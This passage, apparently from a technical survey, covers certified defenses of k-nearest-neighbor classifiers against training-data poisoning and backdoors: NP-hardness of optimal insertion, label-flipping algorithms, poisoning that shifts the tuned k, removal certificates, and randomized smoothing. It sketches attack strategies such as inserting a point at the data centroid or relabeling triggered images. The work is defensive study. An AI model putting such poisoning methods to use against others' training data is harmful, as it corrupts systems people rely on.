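Computing certified accuracy exactly requires finding the best possible attack on the whole test set. In *Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors*, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) study an attacker who can insert a limited number of points and wants to change the labels of as many target inputs as possible. They prove that finding the best places for these points is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker inserts only one point, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

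The count is harder for a whole test set than for a single input because the attacker has to choose which targets to hit together. With k = 1, each target has a ball around it that reaches to its nearest training example. A new point inside the ball becomes the target's nearest neighbor and determines its label. For one target, the attacker can insert a point right on top of it. For many targets, the attacker has to find the location that lies inside the most balls, which means working out which balls have a point in common.

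The hardness proof also lets the number of features, d, grow with the problem. If d is fixed, a known algorithm finds the best location for n targets in time proportional to n^(d+1). For 1,000 targets, that is about 10^9 steps with two features but 10^63 with twenty.

An attacker doesn't need the best attack, though. Vartanian and colleagues give two algorithms. One handles a single insertion and can be stopped at any time to return the best attack found so far, and the other is a greedy algorithm for larger k and larger budgets. On synthetic and real data, they found that kNN was vulnerable in practice and that reducing the number of features was an effective defense. Any attack such an algorithm finds gives an upper bound on certified accuracy.

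Having many features can help the attacker. If each of 1,000 features follows a standard normal distribution, two random points are typically about 45 units apart, but each is only about 32 units from the center. A single point inserted at the center then becomes the nearest neighbor of almost every test input. With k = 1, that insertion can give nearly the whole test set the same label, so the pessimistic bound of zero is almost correct in this case.

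*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that, even for a single input, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of label changes can flip a linear classifier's prediction. In kNN, the number of changes needed follows directly from the vote margin.

### Nearly optimal label flipping

Label flips leave every neighborhood in place, which makes the attacker's problem easier to break into parts. Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, consider two labels, an odd k and an attacker who can flip at most m labels among n training points. The attacker wants kNN to mislabel as many of those n points as possible, judged by their original labels. Their algorithm finds an attack that, on average over its random choices, mislabels at least

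OPT − εn

points, where OPT is the number for the best attack and ε is an error that the user chooses. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the attack falls short of the best by at most 100 points on average.

The algorithm first cuts the space at random into clusters, using larger clusters where the points are sparse. The cuts separate any given point from one or more of its k nearest neighbors with probability at most ε, so on average they affect at most εn points. The size of a cluster depends on k, ε and the number of features d, but not on n, so the algorithm can try every combination of flips within each cluster. It then works through the clusters one by one to find the best way to share the m flips among them.

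The running time is n · 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), where O hides a constant factor. It grows linearly with the number of points, n, but doubly exponentially with d and k/ε. For d = 2, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the inner exponent is 52 even if the hidden constant is 1, so the running time includes a factor of 2 raised to the power of about 4.5 quadrillion, which makes the algorithm impossible to run at these settings. Based on the cluster sizes in the proof, the exponent seems to contain the product of d and k/ε instead of their sum, which would make the algorithm even slower.

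A version with separate training and test sets has an average error of at most εn_test, where n_test is the number of test points. In principle, this also limits any attacker, because the best attack can mislabel at most εn_test more test points than the algorithm's average. For kNN against label flips, grouping test inputs by predicted label gives a guarantee that is looser but takes only seconds to compute.

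## When poisoning can also change k

The vote-margin certificate assumes that an attacker can't influence k. But many kNN programs choose k by trying a list of values on the training data and keeping the one that gives the fewest errors. An attacker who poisons that data may also influence how many neighbors vote.

The usual way to choose k is p-fold cross-validation. The program divides the training set at random into p groups, often ten. It holds out each group in turn, labels its examples using neighbors from the other groups, and counts the errors. It repeats this for every candidate k and keeps the one with the lowest average error. Each poisoned example is therefore tested in one round and can be used as a neighbor in the other p − 1. Li and colleagues note that choosing k on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST can take 30 minutes, while labeling a new digit takes less than one minute.

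Poisoning can change the predicted label of an input x in two ways. In direct influence, poisoned examples become neighbors of x and change the vote. In indirect influence, poisoned examples change k, and therefore how many neighbors vote, even though they may be far from x.

### One distant example

Suppose the candidates are k = 3 and k = 7, and the labels of the seven nearest neighbors of x, nearest first, are A, A, A, B, B, B, B. With k = 3, A wins 3–0, and the margin formula certifies one change. With k = 7, B wins 4–3. On the clean data, ten-fold cross-validation gives 50 errors for k = 3 and 52 for k = 7, so the program uses k = 3.

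Five A's surround a stray B, far from x and all other points. Each A is closer to the B than to any other A. When cross-validation tests one of these A's with k = 3, its nearest neighbors are B A A, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker then inserts a second B right beside the first. The three nearest neighbors become B B A, and the classifier mislabels all five A's. With k = 7 it still labels them correctly, because the four other A's outvote the two B's and the seventh neighbor, whatever its label. It mislabels the inserted B with either k.

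If these seven examples are in seven different groups and the rest of the data stays where it was, k = 3 now makes 56 errors and k = 7 makes 53. The program switches to k = 7, so one distant example is enough to change the label of x to B, even though the formula had certified the original prediction against one change.

### When the fixed-k certificate still holds

The certificate of Jia and colleagues holds when k is fixed beforehand or chosen on trusted data, because their theorem takes k as given. In their experiments, they set k by hand. Li and colleagues call the approach "unsound" because it ignores the indirect influence of poisoned data through the choice of k. They are right about programs that tune k on poisoned data.

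For this purpose, all the data used in tuning has to be trusted. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker arrangement, in which the training set is poisoned but a small validation set, used to compare settings, is clean. They tuned the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, in logistic regression and neural networks. A fixed strength could be too high, which lowered accuracy when there was no attack, or too low, which left the model vulnerable to attack. As they added more poison, the tuned strength rose, which reduced the damage.

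That is a good reason to keep some trusted validation data, but it also shows that the tuned value still depends on the poison. The same is true of k when a kNN user tests each value on trusted examples but lets suspect examples vote. The fixed-k theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only if both the test examples and the voting examples used in tuning are trusted.

A user without trusted data can apply the margin formula to every candidate k. Suppose the candidates are 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, all three give x the label A, and their certificates are 349, 549 and 699. Then no set of 349 changes can alter the label, whichever candidate the program chooses. The list of candidates must be fixed in advance, and small values on it can greatly lower the combined certificate. Including k = 1 reduces it to 0, because k = 1 always has a certificate of 0.

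### Removing up to n suspects

Li and colleagues take a different route, using a definition that Drews and colleagues introduced for decision trees. Let T be the suspect training set, and let n be the largest number of examples that an attacker may have contributed. The possible clean sets are

Δ_n(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n},

that is, T itself and every set that results from removing up to n examples from it. The prediction for x is n-poisoning robust if x gets the same label on every set in Δ_n(T), with k chosen afresh each time.

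Drews and colleagues count about 10^141 training sets that can result from removing up to 50 examples from a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens. Their decision-tree tool still took only 90 seconds to prove that one handwritten seven keeps its label when up to 192 examples are removed.

For kNN with a fixed k, a short count replaces the enumeration. Let k = 7 be the only candidate, let n = 2, and let the nine nearest neighbors of x be

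A A A A A B B A B.

The current vote is 5–2 for A. After up to two removals, the seven voters all come from these nine examples, six A's and three B's. The most damaging removal is of two A's, which leaves a vote of 4–3, so A still wins and the prediction is robust for n = 2.

The margin formula certifies only one change here because it assumes that a B replaces every lost A. But a removal can only bring in the next nearest neighbor, which in this example is another A. If the last two neighbors were both B's, removing two A's would leave the vote at 3–4, and the removal check would do no better than the formula.

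With a single candidate k, the check is complete as well as sound. An attacker could have added n of the examples that vote for the winner, and removing those hurts the winner at least as much as removing any other n examples. The check also covers smaller removals. If removing one example were enough to change the label, a second removal could take out the nearest example that isn't voting, which would leave the same seven votes and the same changed label.

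### Removal compared with replacement

A removal certificate covers an attacker who only inserted examples. If the attacker replaced or relabeled examples, no removal brings the originals back.

Suppose two of the five nearest A's in the example were B's until an attacker relabeled them. On the clean data, B would have won 4–3. The removal check still certifies A for n = 2 because it doesn't account for turning an A back into a B. If relabeling is a concern, the margin formula is the one to rely on, with its smaller certificate of 1.

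Searching only over removals is also simpler than the insertion problem that Vartanian and colleagues proved NP-hard, because the candidate examples already have known positions. Choosing which ones to remove is still hard when k isn't fixed, because removing even a distant example can affect the prediction.

### Keeping the values of k that could win

Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*, published the first method that covers the tuning step as well as the vote. Their talk, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), explains that the method first finds a set of k values that includes every value cross-validation could choose after up to n removals, and then checks the label predicted for x with each.

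To find the set, the method bounds the number of cross-validation errors for each candidate k. For each held-out example, it checks whether removals could turn a correct label into an error or vice versa. For instance, let k = 3 and n = 2, and suppose the classifier mislabels a held-out star as a square. If the star's five nearest neighbors are three squares and two stars, removing two squares gives the stars a 2–1 majority, so this error could disappear.

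The table shows how the bounds rule out a candidate, using invented numbers.

| Candidate k | Errors now | Fewest possible | Most possible | Could win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 13 | Yes |
| 9 | 15 | 11 | 20 | No |

Whatever the attacker contributed, k = 3 gives at most 10 errors and k = 9 gives at least 11, so k = 9 cannot be selected. The method then applies the removal check to x with each of the remaining values, k = 1, 3 and 5, and certifies the prediction if the same label survives the check for all three.

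The set can be too large because the bounds allow n fresh removals for each held-out example, although a real attacker has only n in total. Certifying each example in a test set separately is pessimistic for the same reason. A value of k may therefore stay in the set even if no single removal of n examples would make it win. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify a robust prediction when such a value gives x another label.

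On small datasets, Li and colleagues could compare the 2022 method with trying every removal. Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, has 135 training examples and 15 test examples. There are 9,180 ways to remove one or two training examples, and trying them all took 3,086 seconds per test flower. This enumeration found that 14 of the 15 predictions were robust. The 2022 method certified 13 of those 14 in about a second each. Allowing up to three removals raises the number of possibilities to 410,175, and the enumeration hit its two-hour limit on 14 of the 15 flowers.

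The set of possible k values doesn't depend on x, so the method can compute it once for a whole test set. In their talk, Li and colleagues give running times of 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR-10.

### Searching for a removal that changes the label

The method Li and colleagues published in 2023 adds falsification. When it can't quickly certify a prediction, it searches for a removal that changes the label.

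The method starts with a fast test called QuickCertify, which skips cross-validation and assumes that any candidate k could be selected. For each candidate, it takes the k + n nearest neighbors of x, removes n votes for the leading label, and checks that this label still leads. It also requires all candidates to give the same label. The test usually takes less than a second.

QuickCertify is hard to pass when k is small. With k = 1, a test input passes only if its n + 1 nearest neighbors all have the same label, since otherwise removing n votes for the leading label leaves a different one. In the experiments, the candidate values of k ranged from 1 to a tenth of the training set size. An MNIST image could therefore pass at n = 180 only if its 181 nearest training images all had the same label, and three quarters of the test images passed.

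In return, a QuickCertify certificate holds for any rule that picks k from the list, even if the attacker picks k. It also holds however cross-validation divides the data into groups.

If QuickCertify fails, the tool looks for the smallest violating removal for each candidate k. This is the smallest number m of removals among the neighbors of x that changes the winning label. Continue the earlier example with three more neighbors, B A B, and let n = 5:

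| Removals m | Nearest k + m neighbors | Vote after removing m A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 A, 2 B | 5–2 |
| 1 | 6 A, 2 B | 5–2 |
| 2 | 6 A, 3 B | 4–3 |
| 3 | 6 A, 4 B | **3–4** |
| 4 | 7 A, 4 B | 3–4 |
| 5 | 7 A, 5 B | 2–5 |

If m removals can change the label, any larger number can too, so the tool can use binary search to find the smallest such m. It tries m = 3, which changes the label, then m = 1 and m = 2, which don't, so the smallest is 3. For n = 180, binary search takes about eight checks instead of up to 180.

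If m is larger than n, no permitted removal can change the label with that k, and the tool drops the candidate. Otherwise, any removal set that changes the label with that k must include at least m of the k + n nearest neighbors of x. The other removals can come from anywhere, because cross-validation may choose that k only when distant points are removed. For each removal set that meets this condition, the tool chooses k again and labels x. If the label changes, the tool returns "falsified". If no set changes the label, it returns "certified", and if it reaches the 30-minute limit first, it returns "unknown".

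Choosing k from scratch for every removal set would be too slow, so the tool runs full cross-validation once and stores which examples each candidate k mislabels. After a removal, it retests only the held-out examples that the removal could have affected. An example qualifies if it is still in the training set, has lost one of its K nearest training neighbors, where K is the largest candidate k, and has a label that fails QuickCertify. The tool assumes that the user's program keeps the remaining examples in their original cross-validation groups. A program that draws new groups after each removal could choose a different k by chance. The same search would take much more computation for a neural network, which would have to be retrained for each removal set.

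The condition on neighbors doesn't help when m = 0, which happens when some candidate k already gives x a different label with no removals. In the example of the stray B, the poisoned data leads to k = 7 and the label B, but k = 3 still gives A. Removing the distant poisoned example brings back k = 3, and a search that required removing a neighbor of x would miss this. Li and colleagues report that m = 0 never occurred in their experiments, which is surprising because the candidates ran from 1 into the thousands on the larger datasets. If this is right, a change of k alone could not have flipped any prediction they tested, and every successful attack had to remove at least one neighbor of x. Indirect influence may still have helped, for example by causing a smaller and more fragile k to be selected, but the experiments don't show how often.

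### Certified, falsified and unknown

Li and colleagues tested the tool on six datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation and a single processor thread. They first added up to n randomly altered copies of existing examples to each training set. Digits is a small collection of handwritten numerals, HAR contains smartphone measurements of people's activities, and Letter contains features of printed letters. The last column gives the share that the 2022 method certified.

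| Dataset | n (share of training set) | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Seconds per input | Certified, 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 (2%) | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 | 73.3% |
| Digits | 16 (1%) | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 | 80.6% |
| HAR | 97 (1%) | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 71.7% |
| Letter | 190 (1%) | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 | 5.5% |
| MNIST | 180 (0.3%) | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 | 75.0% |
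| CIFAR-10 | 150 (0.3%) | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 | 36.0% |

The 2023 tool left few cases undecided, but it certified barely more predictions than the 2022 method. On the four largest datasets, the certified shares differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 2022 method certified slightly more on Digits. Iris was the only dataset with a real gain, from 11 certified flowers to 13. Almost all of the improvement came from falsification, which changed results from "unknown" to "not robust".

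This result is expected, because the tool can falsify a prediction by finding one damaging removal set, but to certify a prediction that QuickCertify has rejected, it must rule out every remaining set. That is feasible for three removals from 135 flowers but not for 150 removals from 50,000 photographs. On MNIST with n = 1, QuickCertify certified 90% of the test images, and the other 10% stayed unknown because the tool found no violation and could not finish the search. At n = 180, only 2% were unknown, since a larger budget makes violations easier to find.

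The 2023 tool takes much longer to give its extra answers. The 2022 method took about one second per input on every dataset. At 558 seconds per photograph, the 2023 tool would need about 65 days on one thread for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A user who only wants certificates gets nearly as many from the 2022 method. The 2023 tool's search is worth the time when someone has to decide what to do about a particular uncertified prediction.

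The low figure for Letter seems less alarming given how small its classes are. The training set has 18,999 examples of 26 letters, or about 730 per letter, so 190 removals could eliminate a quarter of the examples of one letter. On MNIST, 180 removals are about 3% of the examples of one digit. Expressing n as a share of the whole training set hides this difference.

Li and colleagues also ran the fixed-k margin formula. At these values of n, it certified no predictions on the first four datasets, 61.9% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formula, which protects against replacements as well as insertions. Certifying 190 changes would also require a k of at least 380, and cross-validation often picks much smaller values. The stray B proves that the formula is unsound when k is tuned, but the published totals don't show whether it ever certified a prediction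 that the search then falsified.

### The removal set as evidence

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) proposes two uses for a removal set like the one the 2023 tool returns with each "falsified" result. The set's size measures how fragile the prediction is, and its contents give people grounds to contest a decision. For example, a student given a poor grade by an automatic essay marker could argue that the few training essays behind the grade were themselves badly marked. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier misclassified a favorable film review as negative. Removing a single training review, which also mentioned sex and drugs but was otherwise quite different, would have reversed the prediction.

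Yang and colleagues worked with logistic regression, where every training example affects the same weights, so they had to estimate the effect of removing examples and then retrain to check it. With features from the language network BERT, their algorithm proposed a set of examples to remove for 90% of the tweets they tested, but the prediction flipped for only 68%. In kNN with a fixed k, counting votes gives the smallest set that flips the prediction exactly.

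Neither kind of set identifies the attacker's examples. In the table of removals above, any three of the six A's among the ten nearest neighbors form such a set, so there are 20 sets of the smallest size. All six A's could be genuine examples of a class that has few examples near x. "Falsified" means that the label depends on n or fewer examples, so a user who can't vouch for those examples should not rely on the label. To find out whether anyone tampered with the data, the user would have to check where those examples came from.

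## Certificates from adding noise to the training set

The vote margin and the removal check count altered examples, regardless of how much each one changed. If an attacker blends a faint pattern into 1,000 training images, the margin formula counts this as 1,000 arbitrary replacements, and k must be at least 2,000 to certify anything. The certificate from randomized smoothing instead bounds the total amount of change, so it can cover a faint pattern on many images but gives little protection against a few large changes.

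Researchers first used randomized smoothing against evasion. This method adds random noise to the test image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Rosenfeld points out that the theory applies to any function of any input, including a function that takes a training set, trains a classifier on it and labels a test input x. The noise can therefore go into the training set.

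Let h(x, D) be the label that an ordinary classifier trained on D gives to x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example, and write D + ε for the result. The smoothed probability of a label y is

q(y) = P(h(x, D + ε) = y),

and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest q. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, turned this into a certificate against backdoor attacks.

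### How far an attacker can move the probabilities

Let p_A be the smoothed probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Let δ_i be the change that the attacker made to the features of example i, and ‖δ_i‖ its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The predicted label for x is the same with and without these changes if

√(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

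Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from treating the whole training set as one long list of numbers, which is a single point in a high-dimensional space. The noise spreads this point into a round cloud, and the attack shifts the cloud by Δ, the distance on the left side of the formula. The winning label corresponds to a region that contains a share p_A of the cloud. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on telling two distributions apart. The share in this worst-case region falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Δ/σ), so the winner keeps at least that much. By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + Δ/σ). The winner stays ahead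 as long as Δ/σ is less than half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit on the total change is 0.64. That covers 41 images changed by 0.1 each, or 10 changed by 0.2, but not one image changed by 1. If the attacker adds the same pattern to r examples, the largest pattern size the certificate covers is proportional to 1/√r.

### Faint patterns, but not white squares or new labels

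The white square that Jia and colleagues pasted onto MNIST digits turns 25 black pixels white. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change has Euclidean length 5. With σ = 0.5 and two labels, certifying robustness to even one such image would require Φ⁻¹(p_A) to exceed 10, so p_A would have to be within 10⁻²³ of 1. Replacing an image with an unrelated one is usually a large change too, so certifying robustness to attacks of this kind requires the vote-margin certificate.

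A less obvious gap is that the certificate doesn't cover changes to labels. Weber and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a pattern to some images and relabels them, but their theorem compares two training sets with the same labels. If someone puts a faint dot on 50 images of ships and labels them "truck", the certificate shows only that the dots didn't change the prediction. The wrong labels could still have changed it. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can defeat the method.

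As with the vote-margin certificate, the test input is the same on both sides of the comparison, including any trigger it carries.

### Exact probabilities for kNN

For most classifiers, nobody can calculate q directly, because it depends on the classifier that training would produce from every possible noisy dataset. kNN has no training step, so only the distances from x to the training examples matter, and the noise changes each distance independently. The squared distance from x to a noisy example follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, so finding q becomes a counting problem.

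The idea came from work on missing data. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers a training table with missing values, such as an unknown age. If N rows each have M possible versions, there are M^N possible training sets. For a fixed k and a fixed number of labels, the paper's algorithm counts how many of these sets lead kNN to each label, in time that grows only slightly faster than N × M. If every set leads to the same label, an attacker who can only choose among the listed versions cannot change the prediction.

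Weber and colleagues replace the list of versions with Gaussian noise. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the squared distance from x into L levels. Examples in the same level count as equally close, and the one that comes first in the dataset ranks ahead.
2. For each training example, compute the probability that the noise puts it in each level.
3. Choose an example and a level, and suppose that this example lands there and is the last of the k neighbors. For each label, find the probability that a given number of examples with that label rank ahead of it.
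4. Multiply these probabilities together, and by the probability from step 2. This gives the probability of one particular vote count with this last neighbor.
5. Add up the results for all examples, all levels and all vote counts in which y wins. The total is q(y).

Each noisy training set has exactly one last neighbor, in exactly one level, so the sum neither misses nor repeats anything.

Step 3 adds one example at a time to avoid listing every combination. Suppose two stars have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 of ranking ahead of the chosen example. After the first star, the probability is 0.2 that no star is ahead and 0.8 that one is. Adding the second star gives 0.1 for none, 0.5 for one and 0.4 for two. A hundred stars have 2^100 combinations, but with k = 3 the algorithm never needs to track counts of stars ahead above three.

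The running time is at most proportional to k^(C+2) · n² · L · C, where C is the number of labels and n the number of training examples. For k = 1, a faster version runs in time linear in n. The number of ways to split k votes among the labels is smaller than k^C but still grows quickly with k. With ten labels, there are 220 ways for k = 3 and about 5 × 10²⁷ for k = 5,000, the value Jia and colleagues used. The training set also has to be small, since n² · L alone is about 7 × 10¹¹ for all 60,000 MNIST digits and 200 levels.

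### Three training examples on a line

Suppose k = 1, σ = 0.5 and the test input is at 0 on a number line. The training set has an A at 0.5, a B at 1 and an A at 1.5, in that order. Distances have two levels, "near" (less than 1 unit from the input) and "far". With noise added, the three examples are near with probabilities 0.84, 0.50 and 0.16.

| Nearest neighbor | When this happens | Probability |
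|---|---|---|
| First A | It is near | 0.84 |
| B | It is near and the first A is far | 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08 |
| Second A | It is near and the other two are far | 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.16 ≈ 0.01 |
| First A | All three are far, and it comes first in the dataset | 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.84 ≈ 0.07 |

So q(A) = 0.92 and q(B) = 0.08, and the certificate allows a total change of 0.70. No sampling was necessary.

The true tolerance is larger. The best attack of size 0.70 moves the first A out to about 1.1 and the B in to about 0.64, which raises q(B) to only 0.44. Weber and colleagues prove that no method using only p_A and p_B can give a better bound, because some classifier with those probabilities would fail just beyond it. That classifier need not be kNN, so a certificate that also used the positions of the training examples could be larger.

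### Why networks need sampling

A neural network has no such shortcut. To estimate q, Weber and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of the training set for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on each copy and counted the networks' votes for each test image. Rosenfeld calls training thousands of networks from scratch "wildly intractable". Weber and colleagues reduced the computation by starting from pre-trained weights and fine-tuning on a small sample of the data.

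Vote counts only estimate p_A and p_B, so the certificate has to use a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B. Weber and colleagues set the probability that these bounds fail to 0.001. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the lower bound on p_A is then only about 0.993, which limits the certified change to about 2.5σ. With 200 networks the limit is about 1.8σ. The exact kNN calculation has no such limit, and Weber and colleagues found that it could still certify some predictions against larger changes.

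Networks trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. Weber and colleagues therefore used a hash of each trained network to generate a fixed noise pattern, which they added to every image that network was tested on. On ImageNette this raised certified accuracy for small changes from about 20% to about 80%.

kNN is not the only classifier that avoids sampling. Rosenfeld describes a defense against label flipping that uses fixed features and fits a linear classifier by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a standard inequality can bound the effect of randomly flipped labels without any sampling, and the certificate is deterministic. On MNIST images of ones and sevens, an undefended network did worse than chance once an attacker had flipped 4% of the labels, while this classifier still had a certified accuracy of 75%.

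### Results on emails, digits and photographs

Weber and colleagues tested smoothed kNN with k = 3 and 200 distance levels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. They used three triggers: one altered pixel, four altered pixels and a noise pattern blended into the whole input. Each trigger had length 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a one-pixel trigger of this length changes the pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white.

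The last two columns include only triggered inputs on which the attack had fooled ordinary kNN. The ranges cover the three triggers.

| Dataset | σ | Accuracy without trigger, ordinary kNN | Accuracy without trigger, smoothed kNN | Correct despite the attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 50.0–58.3% | 33.3–41.7% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 83.2% | 77.3% | 7.9–8.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
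| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.6–1.8% |

Ordinary kNN would score 0% in the last two columns by construction, so these figures aren't comparable with certified accuracies for a whole test set. Smoothed networks did much better on images, with 23–25% certified on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the same kind of test.

The Spambase result is the only encouraging one for kNN, and it may rest on very few test emails. The three certified shares, 36.4%, 33.3% and 41.7%, match 4 of 11, 4 of 12 and 5 of 12. The training samples were also small: 1% of Spambase and 0.1% of the image datasets, or about 46 emails, 60 digits and 50 photographs. An accuracy of 98.7% seems surprisingly high for kNN with three neighbors and about 46 training emails.

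Weber and colleagues attribute the poor image results to kNN being too simple for raw pixels. The noise probably makes the results worse, because it adds a random amount to every squared distance. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit with σ = 0.5, that amount has a standard deviation of at least 10, so two training digits whose squared distances from x differ by less than that will often switch order. For the 57 features of Spambase with the same σ, the standard deviation is at least 2.7.

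The exact calculation took 2.5 seconds per input, which was two to three times faster than the sampled networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10.

### Adding noise to random subsamples

RAB limits only the total change, whereas Rose and Oprea limit the number of altered examples and the size of each change separately. Their framework uses f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The simplest is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If an attack shifts the distribution of noisy training sets by at most τ in total variation, no label's probability can change by more than τ, so the winning label stays the same if it leads by more than 2τ. Rose and Oprea use a larger set of f-divergences, which gives tighter bounds.

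For the noise and the attacker in RAB, the framework gives exactly RAB's certificate. The improvement comes from adding noise to a small random subsample and training each classifier on that, because the subsample leaves out most of the poisoned examples. Suppose a subsample has two examples, drawn with replacement from a training set that is 10% poisoned. The probabilities that it contains zero, one or two poisoned examples are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If the attacker changes each poisoned example by a distance σ, one poisoned example shifts the noisy distribution by 0.38 in total variation and two shift it by 0.52. The average shift is about 0.07. Without noise, any poisoned example in the subsample counts as a shift of 1, so the bound on the average shift is 0.19.

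The gain was large on MNIST images of ones and sevens, with 10,000 networks and changes of length up to 1 to each poisoned training image and to the test image. RAB could certify nothing beyond 0.5% poisoned examples, while the new method kept over 45% certified accuracy at 2%. At 2%, about 260 of the 13,007 training images are poisoned, and RAB has to cover a total change of 16. The new method's subsamples of 100 images contain about two poisoned images each, for a total change of about 1.4.

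The advantage fades as the changes get larger. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, limiting each change to length 1 gave much larger certificates than allowing arbitrary changes, but at length 2 the certificates were nearly equal. The framework can also cover changed labels if the defender adds random label flips, but this beat subsampling without noise only on datasets with two classes.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) derives related certificates from differential privacy, which limits how much a random output reveals about any one record. It bounds the effects of training noise and test noise separately and then combines the bounds, so one certificate can cover both up to R added or removed training examples and a small trigger on the test image. Its experiments, like those of Rose and Oprea,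 used only neural networks.

Rose and Oprea's certificates hold for any base classifier, including a kNN that votes on noisy subsamples. Sampling would take much less computation for kNN because each sample requires new distances but no training. An exact calculation also seems possible if the subsampling keeps each example independently with a fixed probability. Each example's chance of ranking ahead of another would be multiplied by that probability, and the rest of Weber and colleagues' algorithm would still work. Rose and Oprea suggest looking for exact solutions of this kind to avoid training thousands of models.

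## Nearest neighbors in the feature space of a deep network

Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to judge whether two images show similar things. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel if the dog has moved, while photographs of a dog and a cat on the same lawn share most of the background. An encoder is a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. A good encoder gives the two dog photographs similar features, so kNN can find neighbors by comparing features instead of pixels.

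The vote-margin certificate still holds if the encoder is fixed, meaning that the suspect training set can't influence its weights. The proof requires the untouched examples to stay in the same order when ranked by distance from the input x. With a fixed encoder, the distance from x to a training image depends only on those two images, so altering one image can't reorder the others. Each poisoned example therefore still changes at most one vote. The same reasoning applies to rNN and its joint guarantees, with r measured in feature space.

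Jia and colleagues allow any distance measure. People often compare features by cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the two feature vectors. Distances based on it can violate the triangle inequality, but the proof doesn't use it.

How far a poisoned image moves in feature space also doesn't matter for a certificate that counts training examples, because the proof already allows new examples to land anywhere. Certificates against evasion are harder to carry over to feature space. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that an encoder can turn a tiny change in the test image into an arbitrarily large move in feature space. A certified distance between features therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to pixel changes without a bound on the encoder's sensitivity.

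### Better features, larger margins

The encoder changes only the votes in the formula. With k = 5,000, a prediction can withstand 500 changes if the winning label leads by about 1,000 votes, a fifth of the total. Suppose that with edge histograms, a photograph of a truck gets 1,500 votes for "truck" and 1,100 for "automobile". If "truck" loses ties, the certificate is 199. If an encoder groups trucks more tightly and the vote becomes 3,500 to 700, the certificate rises to 1,399.

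Jia and colleagues measured this effect with CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. On CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000, replacing edge histograms with CLIP features raised the certified accuracy of kNN at 500 poisoned examples by 43.0% (presumably percentage points). Certified accuracy also improved for rNN. The limit of k/2 still applies to kNN, so even with a perfect encoder it could not have been certified against more than 2,500 changes.

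An encoder that works well in other classifiers isn't necessarily the best one for kNN. *SAGE* points out that ordinary training makes classes easy to separate with a linear classifier but isn't designed to place similar images near each other. To train its own encoder, *SAGE* splits each batch into reference and query images and predicts each query's label by a vote among the references, with more similar references counting for more. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to improve those predictions. The encoder reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after about 30 minutes of training. *SAGE* uses it to look for poisoned data, but the same training objective should also suit kNN.

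Good features help less when labeled examples are scarce. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, tested kNN with ten labeled examples for each of five classes. They used CLIP for images, and they used GraphCLIP, a similar model for graphs, for citation networks of scientific papers. The table gives certified accuracy by number of poisoned examples.

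| Dataset | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
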